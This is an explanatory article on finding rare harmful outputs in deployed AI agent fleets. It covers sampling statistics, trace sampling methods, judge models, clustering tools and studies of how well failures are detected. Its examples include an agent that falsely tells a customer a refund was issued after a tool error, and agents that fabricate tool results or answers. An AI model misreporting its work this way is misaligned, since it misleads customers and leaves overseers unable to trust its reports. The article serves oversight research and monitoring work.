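The refund agent's false reply cost about $0.037 and took 4.0 seconds, both ordinary for its work. Reporting the failure and opening a ticket for a human would probably have cost more, because it would need another tool call and another model call. With 3,400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the extra model call would add about $0.016, or over 40%, so a chart of expensive requests would rank the accurate reply above the false one.

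Most of the causes of high cost above are also harmless to the customer. The answer is still correct when a user pauses for an hour or describes the task badly, or when a developer puts a timestamp in the wrong place. If cost is unrelated to whether a reply is false, reading the most expensive 1% of traces will find about 1% of the false replies, no better than a random sample of the same size.

High token use in a request may be weakly linked to false claims of success. Bai and colleagues found that eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. In Advani's customer-service tests, failed runs often ended with a false claim of success. However, these results come from different agents doing different work, and an agent that gives up early and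 claims success could use fewer tokens than one that keeps trying. The workload studies compared cost with accuracy or speed and did not check whether the agents' replies were honest.

Token counts, cost and latency are good warnings of some harms that take extra steps. If a refund tool pays the customer but times out before confirming, an agent that retries could pay several times, and the repeated calls would increase the trace's length and cost. A runaway loop also takes extra steps, and it harms whoever pays the bill. But an agent can make a false statement without any extra steps, so tail sampling that keeps only slow or costly traces would discard a trace of normal speed and cost that contains one. An agent that claims to have looked up an order without calling the lookup tool would even be faster and cheaper than usual, so an alarm only for high values would miss it.

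## Why do averages hide rare events, and how many traces must be checked to find one?

Suppose a company's agents handle 1,000,000 requests a day and one output in 50,000 is harmful, or 20 a day. The company scores the quality of every output from 0 to 1. The scores average 0.9, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.3, as they would if, for example, nine outputs in ten passed a check and scored 1 while the rest scored 0. These numbers are invented, but the same calculations work for any group of agents.

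### The effect on the daily average

If 20 of a day's 1,000,000 outputs are harmful and score 0, while ordinary outputs average 0.9, the harmful ones lower the daily mean by 0.9 × 20 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.000018.

The mean also moves by chance, because each day brings a different mix of easy and hard requests. The usual size of that movement is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of requests. Here it is 0.3 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.0003. That is about 17 times the fall that the harmful outputs cause, so no chart of the daily mean could show that fall.

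Collecting more data hardly helps, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests. The company would need about 1.1 billion requests, or three years of traffic, before the fall in the mean reached two standard errors. It would also need to know exactly what the mean would have been without the harmful outputs, and the agents would have to stay the same throughout. A fall of two standard errors in a single day would require about 670 harmful outputs instead of 20.

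Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that harmful outputs score badly. The refund agent's false reply was clear and polite, so a scorer given only the reply might rate it 1. If all 20 harmful outputs scored 0, they would share that score with about 100,000 ordinary failures. Someone who read only the worst-scoring traces would find about one harmful output in every 5,000 traces.

### Reading traces at random

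The share of traces that contain the behaviour is its prevalence, p. A random trace is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n random traces are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one harmful trace is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Traces read | Chance of at least one harmful trace |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 18% |
| 50,000 | 63% |
| 150,000 | 95% |
| 230,000 | 99% |

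If one trace in 50,000 contains a harmful output, a reviewer must check about 150,000 randomly sampled traces for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance that n traces include no event of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which here must equal 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. With only 50,000 traces, more than a third of samples would contain no harmful output. At a minute each, 150,000 traces would take one person more than 300 eight-hour days and would include three harmful outputs on average.

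The formula assumes that the reader recognises every harmful trace. A reader who notices only half of them needs to read 300,000 traces. The sample also has to be random across the whole period. If all 20 harmful outputs followed a bad software update at two in the afternoon, someone who read the first 150,000 traces of the morning would find none of them.

### When the sample is clean

An engineer who reads 3,000 random traces would find no harmful outputs 94% of the time even if the fleet produced 20 a day. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the fleet has no problem, though it does set an upper limit on how large the problem could be.

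The rule of three gives that limit. If n random traces contain no cases, the 95% upper limit on the prevalence is about 3/n, which here is 1 in 1,000. The rule comes from solving the same equation for p instead of n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper about small medical trials, gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 10 traces the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%, but for 3,000 the two are almost identical. The engineer's clean sample therefore can't rule out a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, at which the fleet would produce 1,000 harmful outputs a day, nearly 50 times the real number.

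Drug researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and also works for subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 300 of the engineer's 3,000 traces involved refunds, the limit for refunds is 1 in 100. The paper also warns that treating the limit as the actual frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

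*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. With traces, if the engineer would notice only half of the harmful outputs, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. If content capture were off, 3,000 clean traces would provide no evidence about whether replies were false.

### Head sampling

So far the company has stored every trace, but many operators keep only some of them. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes head sampling, in which the software decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible, before anyone knows how the request will turn out. The software usually bases this decision on the trace ID, so every service that handles the request makes the same decision and the trace has no missing spans.

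Head sampling at 1% would keep 10,000 of the fleet's traces a day. On average, it would store one harmful trace about every five days, among 50,000 others. Many real systems keep less. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tracing program Jaeger keeps 0.1% by default and that some production systems keep as little as 0.001%. At that lowest rate, the fleet would store one harmful trace about every 14 years.

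According to OpenTelemetry's guide, a sample of 1% or less often represents the other 99% very accurately. This is true of averages. With 10,000 traces, the standard error of the fleet's mean quality is 0.003, which is good enough for most purposes. The guide also suggests that services with tens of small traces per second or fewer might not need to sample. The fleet averages about 12 requests a second, so the company may be able to keep every trace, although agent traces that include captured content are not small.

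Operators can estimate totals from a sample by weighting each trace they keep by the inverse of its probability of being kept. OpenTelemetry's draft specification *TraceState Handling* calls this weight an adjusted count. A trace with a 1% chance of being kept counts as 100. Averaged over many days, the estimates give the correct figure of 20 harmful outputs a day. An estimate from a single day is nearly useless, because it would be 0 on about four days out of five and 100 or more on the rest.

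### Tail sampling

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after most or all of the request's spans are available. An operator can keep every trace that contains an error, every slow trace, or a larger share of the traces from a newly released service. A rule that kept all errors would keep the trace of the refund agent's false reply, but not the version in which the tool returned "ok" with an empty result.

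Tail sampling helps more when harmful traces are more likely than others to look unusual. Suppose 2% of the fleet's traces are slow or contain an error, and half of the harmful traces are among them. A rule that keeps every slow or error-containing trace stores 20,000 traces a day, 10 of them harmful. The prevalence among stored traces is then 1 in 2,000, and a reader needs to check about 6,000 of them, rather than 150,000, for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. But if harmful traces are no more likely than others to be slow or contain an error, the prevalence among stored traces is still 1 in 50,000.

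Tail sampling also takes more computing resources, because the system has to collect every span before it can discard any. According to OpenTelemetry's guide, this can take dozens or hundreds of machines, and an overloaded tail sampler may have to switch to simpler methods.

### Retroactive sampling

Zhang and colleagues built Hindsight to avoid that overhead. They reasoned that writing trace data to a machine's own memory adds little overhead, and that most of it comes from sending the data elsewhere and processing it. Every machine records every request in local memory, and new data gradually overwrites old. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger. Hindsight then follows a trail of addresses that the request left on each machine, collects the pieces and stores the full trace. The researchers compare it to a car's dashboard camera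 that saves the last hour of footage after a jolt.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared head sampling, tail sampling and Hindsight on a simulated system of 93 services modelled on traffic at the Chinese company Alibaba. They labelled 1% of requests at random as the ones worth catching. Head sampling at 1% caught about 1% of them. Tail sampling caught nearly all at 1,000 requests a second but only 28% at 3,000, because the overloaded collector dropped spans and left traces incomplete. Hindsight caught 99% to 100% at every load and reduced the system's peak capacity by less than 3.5% compared with no tracing.

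The fleet's 12 requests a second are far below the load at which tail sampling failed, so a company of that size needs Hindsight less than a very large service would. A trigger can also retrieve the traces of several recent requests, which is useful when one request causes trouble for another. In a test on a file-storage system, a slow request triggered Hindsight to collect the traces of the ten requests before it, including the resource-intensive one that had caused the delay.

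Hindsight shares tail sampling's main weakness, though, because it works only for symptoms that a program can detect quickly. With 100 MB of memory on each machine, Hindsight recovered over 90% of traces when the trigger came within three seconds, but under 20% when it came after 6.4 seconds. The researchers estimate that the default of 1 GB gives about a minute, and a machine that produces less trace data would have longer. A judge model might read a refund trace and fire a trigger within that time, but a customer complaint the next day would come too late.

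### Checking risky traces more often

A company that can guess which traces are riskier can read more of those and still estimate the overall rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this for posts. Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. An existing safety model gives each post a risk score, and the chance of drawing a post for review is proportional to its views multiplied by its score. The analysts then divide each result by the probability of drawing that post, which corrects for drawing risky posts more often.

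Suppose a crude risk score puts 50,000 of the fleet's traces for the day in a high-risk group, which contains 16 of the 20 harmful ones. The company reads 10,000 traces from this group, or one in five, and 10,000 from the remaining 950,000, or one in 95. To estimate the day's total, it counts each harmful trace found in the first group as 5 and each one found in the second as 95. On average the sample contains 3.2 harmful traces from the first group and 0.042 from the second, so the estimate averages 3.2 × 5 + 0.042 × 95, or 20. The chance of finding at least one harmful trace is 97%, compared with 33% for a plain random sample of 20,000 traces.

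Pinterest saw gains of a similar size. Across three policy areas, the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

Low-risk traces must still have some chance of being selected. If a tail sampling rule discards every ordinary-looking trace, no weighting can recover what those traces contained. Pinterest's formula therefore adds a small constant to each score. Favoring high scores too heavily also makes the estimate less precise, because the few low-scoring cases in the sample then carry very large weights. In a simulation, sampling by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original score. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct but became up to 63% less precise.

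### Screening every trace

The company could also have a judge model read all 1,000,000 traces. Three rates describe how well this works. Recall is the share of harmful traces that the judge flags, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless traces that it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged traces that are harmful. If r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate,

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)).

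If the judge has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it flags 18 of the 20 harmful traces and about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones, so its precision is 1.8%. Someone reading the flagged traces would see about 56 false alarms for each real case. Precision is this low because there are about 50,000 harmless traces for each harmful one. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, a single judge would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 56,000.

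A second judge can check the traces that the first one flags. It reads only about 1,000 traces, so it can be a slower and more expensive model. Suppose it has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traces | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| First judge's flags | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Second judge's flags | 16 | 10 | 62% |

A person could read the remaining 26 traces in about half an hour. However, using two judges in sequence lowers recall to 81%, because each misses 10% of the harmful traces it checks and the second never receives the two that the first missed. Recall also varies among real judges, and Dobi and colleagues found double-digit differences between individual models.

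The table assumes that the two judges make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Many of the first judge's 1,000 false alarms may share a feature that makes them look harmful, such as an angry customer or a refund that failed once and then went through. A second judge that reads the same text may make the same mistake, especially if it is a similar model. If it wrongly flags half of these traces instead of 1%, it passes on 500 false alarms with the 16 real cases, and the precision is about 3% instead of 62%. If the same model gives the same answers twice, the second stage removes nothing.

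Shared errors between the two judges can raise the combined recall slightly, because the harmful traces the first judge caught may also be easy for the second to catch. But this gains at most two cases a day, while shared errors can also add hundreds of false alarms. The company should measure the second judge's false-positive rate on traces the first judge has flagged, because a test on random traces would give too low a figure. Using different evidence in the second stage, such as the payment company's list of refunds, would also help.

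### Counts are aggregates too

A dashboard can reveal rare harm if it tracks an exact count of harmful outputs instead of a mean score. Chance variation in the mean comes from all 1,000,000 requests. Harmless requests add nothing to the count, so its variation comes only from the harmful ones and is typically about √20, or 4.5 a day. If the number doubled from 20 to 40, the chart would show it the same day.

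The usefulness of such a chart depends on the accuracy of the flags it counts. The first judge would flag about 1,018 outputs a day, and that count would vary by about 32. If the number of harmful outputs doubled, the judge would flag 18 more, which is well within the normal variation. Assuming the two judges' errors are independent, about 26 flags a day would remain after the second judge, varying by 5, so the 16 flags added by a doubling would be visible.

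An operator can try to correct the first count for false alarms. Dobi and colleagues use a formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f).

With 1,018 flags in a million traces, an f of 0.1% and an r of 90%, this correction gives the right answer of 20 a day. But f must be very accurate. If the real false-positive rate is 0.101% and the company uses 0.1%, the estimate rises to 31. Measuring f to within 1% of its value would take about 10 million labelled harmless traces. Pinterest applies the correction only when false positives become a noticeable share of the measured rate, and it treats sudden rises as suspect until someone has checked them.

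Splitting a metric into groups can also expose a fault that the overall average hides, if the harm is concentrated in one group. The table shows the case where all 20 harmful outputs come from one version of an agent or one set of customers.

| Requests in the group | Fall in the group's mean | Standard error | Fall ÷ standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
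| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.003 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.0095 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 6 |

The fault is obvious in a group of 100, but a group of 10,000 would still need more than ten days of data to show it. If a company splits its traffic into 10,000 groups of 100, a few hundred of them will fall by two standard errors by chance, though a fall of six standard errors would still stand out. Splitting doesn't help if the harm is spread evenly across the groups.

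Pinterest combines both methods. It counts rule-breaking views and uses a single daily sample to break the count down by country, part of the site and age of content. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. Pinterest does not publish the rates, so it is unclear whether any are as low as 1 in 50,000. Still, the system has run every day for over a year, which is good evidence that a dashboard can track a rare harm once someone has defined it.

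Pinterest knows what to count because it starts with a written policy. Splitting by group likewise requires choosing the right groups and recording which group each request belongs to.

Reading traces without a fixed target helps here because the reader can notice several kinds of harm at once. If the fleet had ten unknown faults, each in a different 1 in 50,000 requests, about 15,000 random traces would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The same chance of finding a particular one would still require about 150,000. Even Pinterest goes back to individual items after counting. When the same widely viewed posts keep appearing among the positives, specialists check whether the policy is unclear, the labelling model is wrong or a new kind of threat has emerged.

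### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A clean sample may contain more information than the rule of three uses. A model's replies vary, so a request that got a harmless reply might have got a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses these near misses to predict what will happen with far more requests than anyone has tested.

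They begin by estimating each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the behaviour in question. One way is to run the request many times and count. They convert each probability q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. Statistical theory suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the sample:

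ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast how risky the worst of n requests will be, they set the share to 1/n, find the matching ψ and convert it back to a probability. From a sample of 1,000 requests, they can extend the line to predict the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests, written by a language model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low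 in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is unrealistic. In a smaller test, they ran each request at least 100 times and checked whether the replies contained a key word from the instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

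Applying the method to the fleet would be harder. Running 1,000 of the day's requests 100 times each would take 100,000 agent runs, costing about $3,700 at the refund agent's 3.7 cents a run. The company would also need simulated tools so that the reruns didn't pay out real refunds. The method also needs some requests in the sample to have a measurable risk. If every request had the same 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful output, the 100,000 runs would produce two harmful outputs on average. Nearly all the estimated probabilities would be zero, so there would be no line to fit. Forecasting is more promising when the harm is concentrated in certain requests.

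Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as were in the sample, and they always drew the sample and the larger set from the same source. In production, users change what they ask and attackers adapt to what works. The researchers suggest that operators could reduce this problem by continuously updating the forecasts from live traffic, but they did not test this. Someone must also specify a behaviour before the method can estimate its probability.

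Newer methods make rare outputs more common during testing and then correct the estimate to account for this, much as Pinterest does with risky posts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, samples replies from it, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would produce harmful replies. The method estimates the risk for a single request, so it could replace some of the repeated runs.

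In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead search for increasingly severe cases in stages and multiply the probabilities of moving from one stage to the next. For instance, five stages that each keep one case in ten reach a one-in-100,000 event. They needed as few as 200 test runs to estimate the probability of extreme behaviour. But they studied overlong and repetitive replies to artificial, program-generated strings of tokens, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

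## How are large numbers of traces searched, and how accurate is the search?

The 90% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate of the fleet's judge model were assumptions. In controlled tests, the performance of real search methods has ranged from catching 97% of planted faults to ranking failed runs no better than chance, depending on what they had to find and what evidence was available. The methods also differ in whether they can find a problem that nobody has named in advance.

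### Rules and small classifiers

Searching with a rule over the fields and text of a trace takes the least compute of any method, almost none per trace. The shop with the refund agent could list every trace in which a tool span has an error and the final reply contains the words "refund" and "issued". Anyone can see why the rule flagged a trace. But a rule finds only the cases its writer thought of, so this one would miss a reply that said "your money is on its way". *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents work together, found that 75% of failures raised no explicit error, so a rule that depends on an error status would miss most of them.

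Other rules are based on the pattern of steps in a run. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues describe a rule that flags an agent when it repeats the same calls and gets similar content back. The rule can detect a loop whose cause nobody foresaw, but someone had to anticipate loops to write it.

A small classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a false refund in wording that no rule covers. It needs examples of the fault, though, and therefore can't find an unnamed one either. An anomaly detector avoids this by learning only from good runs and flagging whatever looks different. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built one that reads the agent's activations, which are the numbers inside the model as it processes text. For each step it calculates

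z = ‖(h − μ) ÷ σ‖ ÷ √d,

where h is the list of d activations at that step, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations in successful runs. A run's score is the z of its most unusual step.

Such a detector can flag a problem that nobody has named, but it doesn't identify the problem, and many unusual runs are harmless. Activations are available only to someone who runs the model, so a company that pays a provider for a hosted model would have to measure how unusual the text is instead. That worked much less well in the same study.

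### Judge models

A judge model can read one step at a time or a whole trace. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two complement each other. An agent had to find airflow figures for two products in a YouTube video. It never found them and answered "1325, 1250" anyway. The judge that read only the final step gave that step 2 out of 5 but wrote that the answer correctly represented the values. The judge that read the whole trace identified the answer as fabricated, but it missed several malformed calls to a page-scrolling tool that the step-by-step judge caught.

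Traces can be impractically long to read in full. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the median trace had about 108,000 tokens and the largest about 638,000. The paper therefore uses a compact version with one line per span, containing its duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview of the text. Reading all 275 compact traces with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro cost $1.91 (under a cent per trace), compared with $16.45 for the full ones, and the model was no less accurate with the compact traces.

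A judge can also search a trace instead of reading it from start to finish. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system from the data company Scale AI. One model looks up small pieces of the trace and of the final state of the agent's environment, such as saved files. It then proposes claims and cites the location of the evidence for each. A separate checker fetches that evidence and rejects the claim if the evidence doesn't support it. For example, it rejects a claim that a lookup returned $200 if the trace shows $250. Only claims that pass can support a verdict. Verification cost about $3 per run in the company's main test, where each run had 26 criteria on average.

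Whether a judge can find an unnamed problem depends on its instructions. If it is given a checklist, it looks for the items on the list. An open request, such as "report anything this customer would object to", may lead it to report something that nobody expected. But across a million traces, it will describe the same problem in many different ways and mix it with trivial complaints, so somebody has to sort the reports.

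### Clustering

Clustering does this sorting automatically, without anyone having to choose the categories beforehand. A program converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups texts with similar vectors.

Anthropic's *Clio* ("Claude insights and observations", 2024) does this for millions of conversations with its Claude models. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the system's privacy protections, describes Clio's stages, which are roughly as follows.

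1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of one aspect of it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out personal details.
2. Clio groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. It removes groups with few conversations or few users (fewer than 50 conversations, for example) and summarises the rest.
4. A model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.
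5. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with broad topics and move to narrower ones.

Clio can reveal a kind of use that nobody had thought to look for, but its minimum group size makes rare harm hard to see. To protect privacy, Clio removes groups of fewer than 50 conversations. Even if the fleet's 20 harmful outputs a day all landed in one group, Clio would remove that group unless the analysts combined three days of traffic. An operator could lower the minimum, but would then have many more groups to read.

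The grouping also depends on what the model is told to describe. If it describes what the user asked for, a customer who got an honest answer about a failed refund will be in the same group as one who got a false answer. To separate them, the description would have to cover what the tool returned and what the agent claimed, and a person would write that instruction only if they already partly suspected the problem.

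Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, applies similar ideas to agent transcripts. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, a language model searches every transcript for it, and Docent groups the matches. Matches for "the agent claims something it did not do" might fall into groups such as made-up test results, web searches and refunds, including some the user had not considered. Docent is less restricted than a fixed checklist, but a search still begins with a description and doesn't return transcripts that don't match it.

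Companies also sell clustering for production traces. In TWIML AI's podcast episode *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026), the head of Distributional distinguishes monitoring for known signals from analysis that finds "unknown unknowns". His examples include agents that make up a tool's result instead of calling the tool, a failure that standard tests missed. Distributional sells this kind of analysis and sponsored the episode.

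### Human reading

People can recognise a problem they have never seen before, but they are slow. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agent traces with labelled errors, for which annotators were paid $12.66 per trace and took 30 to 40 minutes on each. For another test set, Who&When, three experts needed about 84 hours to label 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. At half an hour per trace, reading the 150,000 random traces needed to find a problem that occurs in 1 in 50,000 traces would take 75,000 hours, although someone looking only for false refunds can read much faster than someone labelling every error.

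*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many traces people must read to see the main kinds of failure. The estimate is based on random samples from 3,211 failed runs, which had 26 detailed labels in 11 broader categories, and on how many of those labels appeared in the samples.

| Failed runs sampled | Detailed labels found |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 80.8% |
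| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty runs were enough to find all 11 broader categories. Misreading a tool's output was among the last labels to appear, and it is similar to the refund agent overlooking an error. The samples also contained only failed runs, whereas in production someone would first have to separate the failures from everything else.

### Noticing that a run failed

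Searching a trace can mean detecting that something went wrong, identifying the type of fault, or finding the step where it happened. In the refund example, the fault is a false claim of success after a tool error, and the step is the final model call. A method that is good at one of these tasks can be useless at another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which task it measures.

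Tests of how well a method notices failed runs often report the AUROC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Naagarajan and Streif used 660 runs of customer-service tasks in which an agent helps a simulated airline or retail customer, and the final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. Only 64 of the runs were successful.

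| What the method uses | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Judge model that reads the run | 0.43 |
| How unusual the text is | 0.55 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Repeated actions | 0.67 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| How unusual the activations are | 0.79 |

Counting steps worked better than asking an LLM judge. The judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, called 99% of the runs failures, so the researchers scored it on the probability it gave to that verdict. It couldn't see the database, and a successful run could end with the same polite handover to a human as a failed one. One mid-sized model with one prompt is weak evidence about judges in general, but Naagarajan and Streif also cite a study by Advani in which five judges, each tried with five prompting strategies, never scored above 0.65 on similar tasks.

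The simple measures were not reliable either. Transcript length scored 0.74 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, and 0.46 on retail tasks, where they were slightly quicker. For failures without any tool errors, even the activations scored only 0.62.

Sanayei and colleagues got far better results with Sauron. They used runs of a personal-assistant agent to make 637 pairs, each with a clean version and one containing a planted fault. The faults came from 13 families, including fabricated claims and mismatches between the trace and the final state. Sauron detected 97% of the planted faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean versions. Other judges did worse even when they had the full trace.

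Better evidence probably explains much of the difference between Sauron and the Mistral judge. Sauron could use written criteria for each task and inspect the files and records the agent left behind. A second test, on 100 unaltered runs, shows how much this evidence matters. Human annotators had marked whether the agent met each of 2,586 criteria, and the researchers scored the judges against these labels using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. All the judges used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

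| Judge | Evidence | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autorubric | Agent's reply | 0.65 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 |
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 0.96 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 |

Most of the improvement over reading only the reply came with access to the final state, which a trace alone may not contain. The trace helped most with criteria about the agent's process, such as whether it had consulted an account before reporting a total. On those criteria, Gandalf scored 0.90 and Sauron 0.97. Agent-as-a-Judge had the same access as Sauron but did worst of all, so access alone is not enough. Sanayei and colleagues were testing their own system, on runs from Scale AI's internal collection. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the fleet would produce about 20,000 false alarms a day.

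### Naming the fault

A judge needs a list of possible faults to classify the ones it finds. MAST, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the most widely used lists for multi-agent systems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises MAST's 14 failure modes in three categories. System design issues include agents that ignore the task's instructions or fail to stop at the right point. Misalignment between agents covers coordination failures, such as one agent ignoring another's message. Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of the result.

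According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Cemri and colleagues developed the list from 150 traces, with an agreement between expert annotators of κ = 0.88, and went on to publish over 1,600 labelled traces. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.88 is high.

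Agreement is not always this good, even among experts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators reached only 0.398 on one label, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people. In *MAESTRO*, three judge models also disagreed on the detailed causes of failures, even though they were given the same final answers, correct answers and failure definitions.

Later studies have used MAST to count failures in their own systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reported rates of 15.7% for step repetition, 13.2% for mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions, and only 0.8% for agents withholding information from each other. None of MAST's 14 failure modes is deception, so the refund agent's false reply would probably be counted as incorrect verification, along with honest mistakes.

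Labels that depend on human judgement can always be disputed. Fault injection avoids this because the researchers cause the fault and know exactly what it was. *When Agentic Executions Fail*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, used this method on five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that writes books. The researchers ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, which gave 25 clean traces and 250 faulty ones. They then removed all signs of the injection and asked models to rank the possible faults.

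DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of faulty traces, compared with about 9% expected from random guessing. The table shows how often the right fault was among the model's top three answers.

| Planted fault | Traces out of 25 |
| --- | --- |
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Slow tool | 11 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 10 |
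| Slow reply from another agent | 7 |
| Corrupted tool output | 4 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | 3 |
| Same call repeated in a loop | 2 |
| Safety check wrongly passed | 1 |
| Oversized response | 0 |

The model recognised faults that came with an error message and missed most of the others. The missed faults included loops, even though each loop contained at least three calls to the same tool with identical input and the compact trace listed the number of repeats. A one-line rule could find these repeats at almost no cost, although it would also flag some legitimate retries. The test didn't include a rule-based detector, which was left for future work, so it doesn't show how much a judge adds to simple rules.

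Giving the models a clean run of the same task for comparison helped. For one smaller model, Qwen3-14B, it raised the detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It didn't improve detection of the faulty safety check, because a wrong "pass" looks the same as a correct one unless the reader knows what the check should have decided. Corrupted tool output became slightly harder to recognise, because a plausible wrong answer doesn't stand out even next to the right one. Production requests rarely have a matching clean run.

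Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, describe a tool that injects faults (delays, lost messages or malformed responses) into a running system and marks them in its traces, so that engineers can compare the faulty run with a normal one. They ran 30 programming tasks five times per condition and added a one-second delay at a single point. In a simple system with two agents, delaying a message between them lengthened runs by about 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents design, write and test software, the same kind of delay lengthened runs by 59 seconds on average.

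The median for ChatDev was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of that average. Some of the extra time may also come from variation between runs, which occurs even without a fault. The experiment measured how a delay spreads and did not test whether anyone could detect it from the trace, but it suggests why the step that looks slow or wrong may be far from the original fault.

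### Finding the step

Who&When tests whether a model can find the agent and the step that caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, which they settled by discussion.

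The study compared three ways for a judge to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing. On logs of around 100 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

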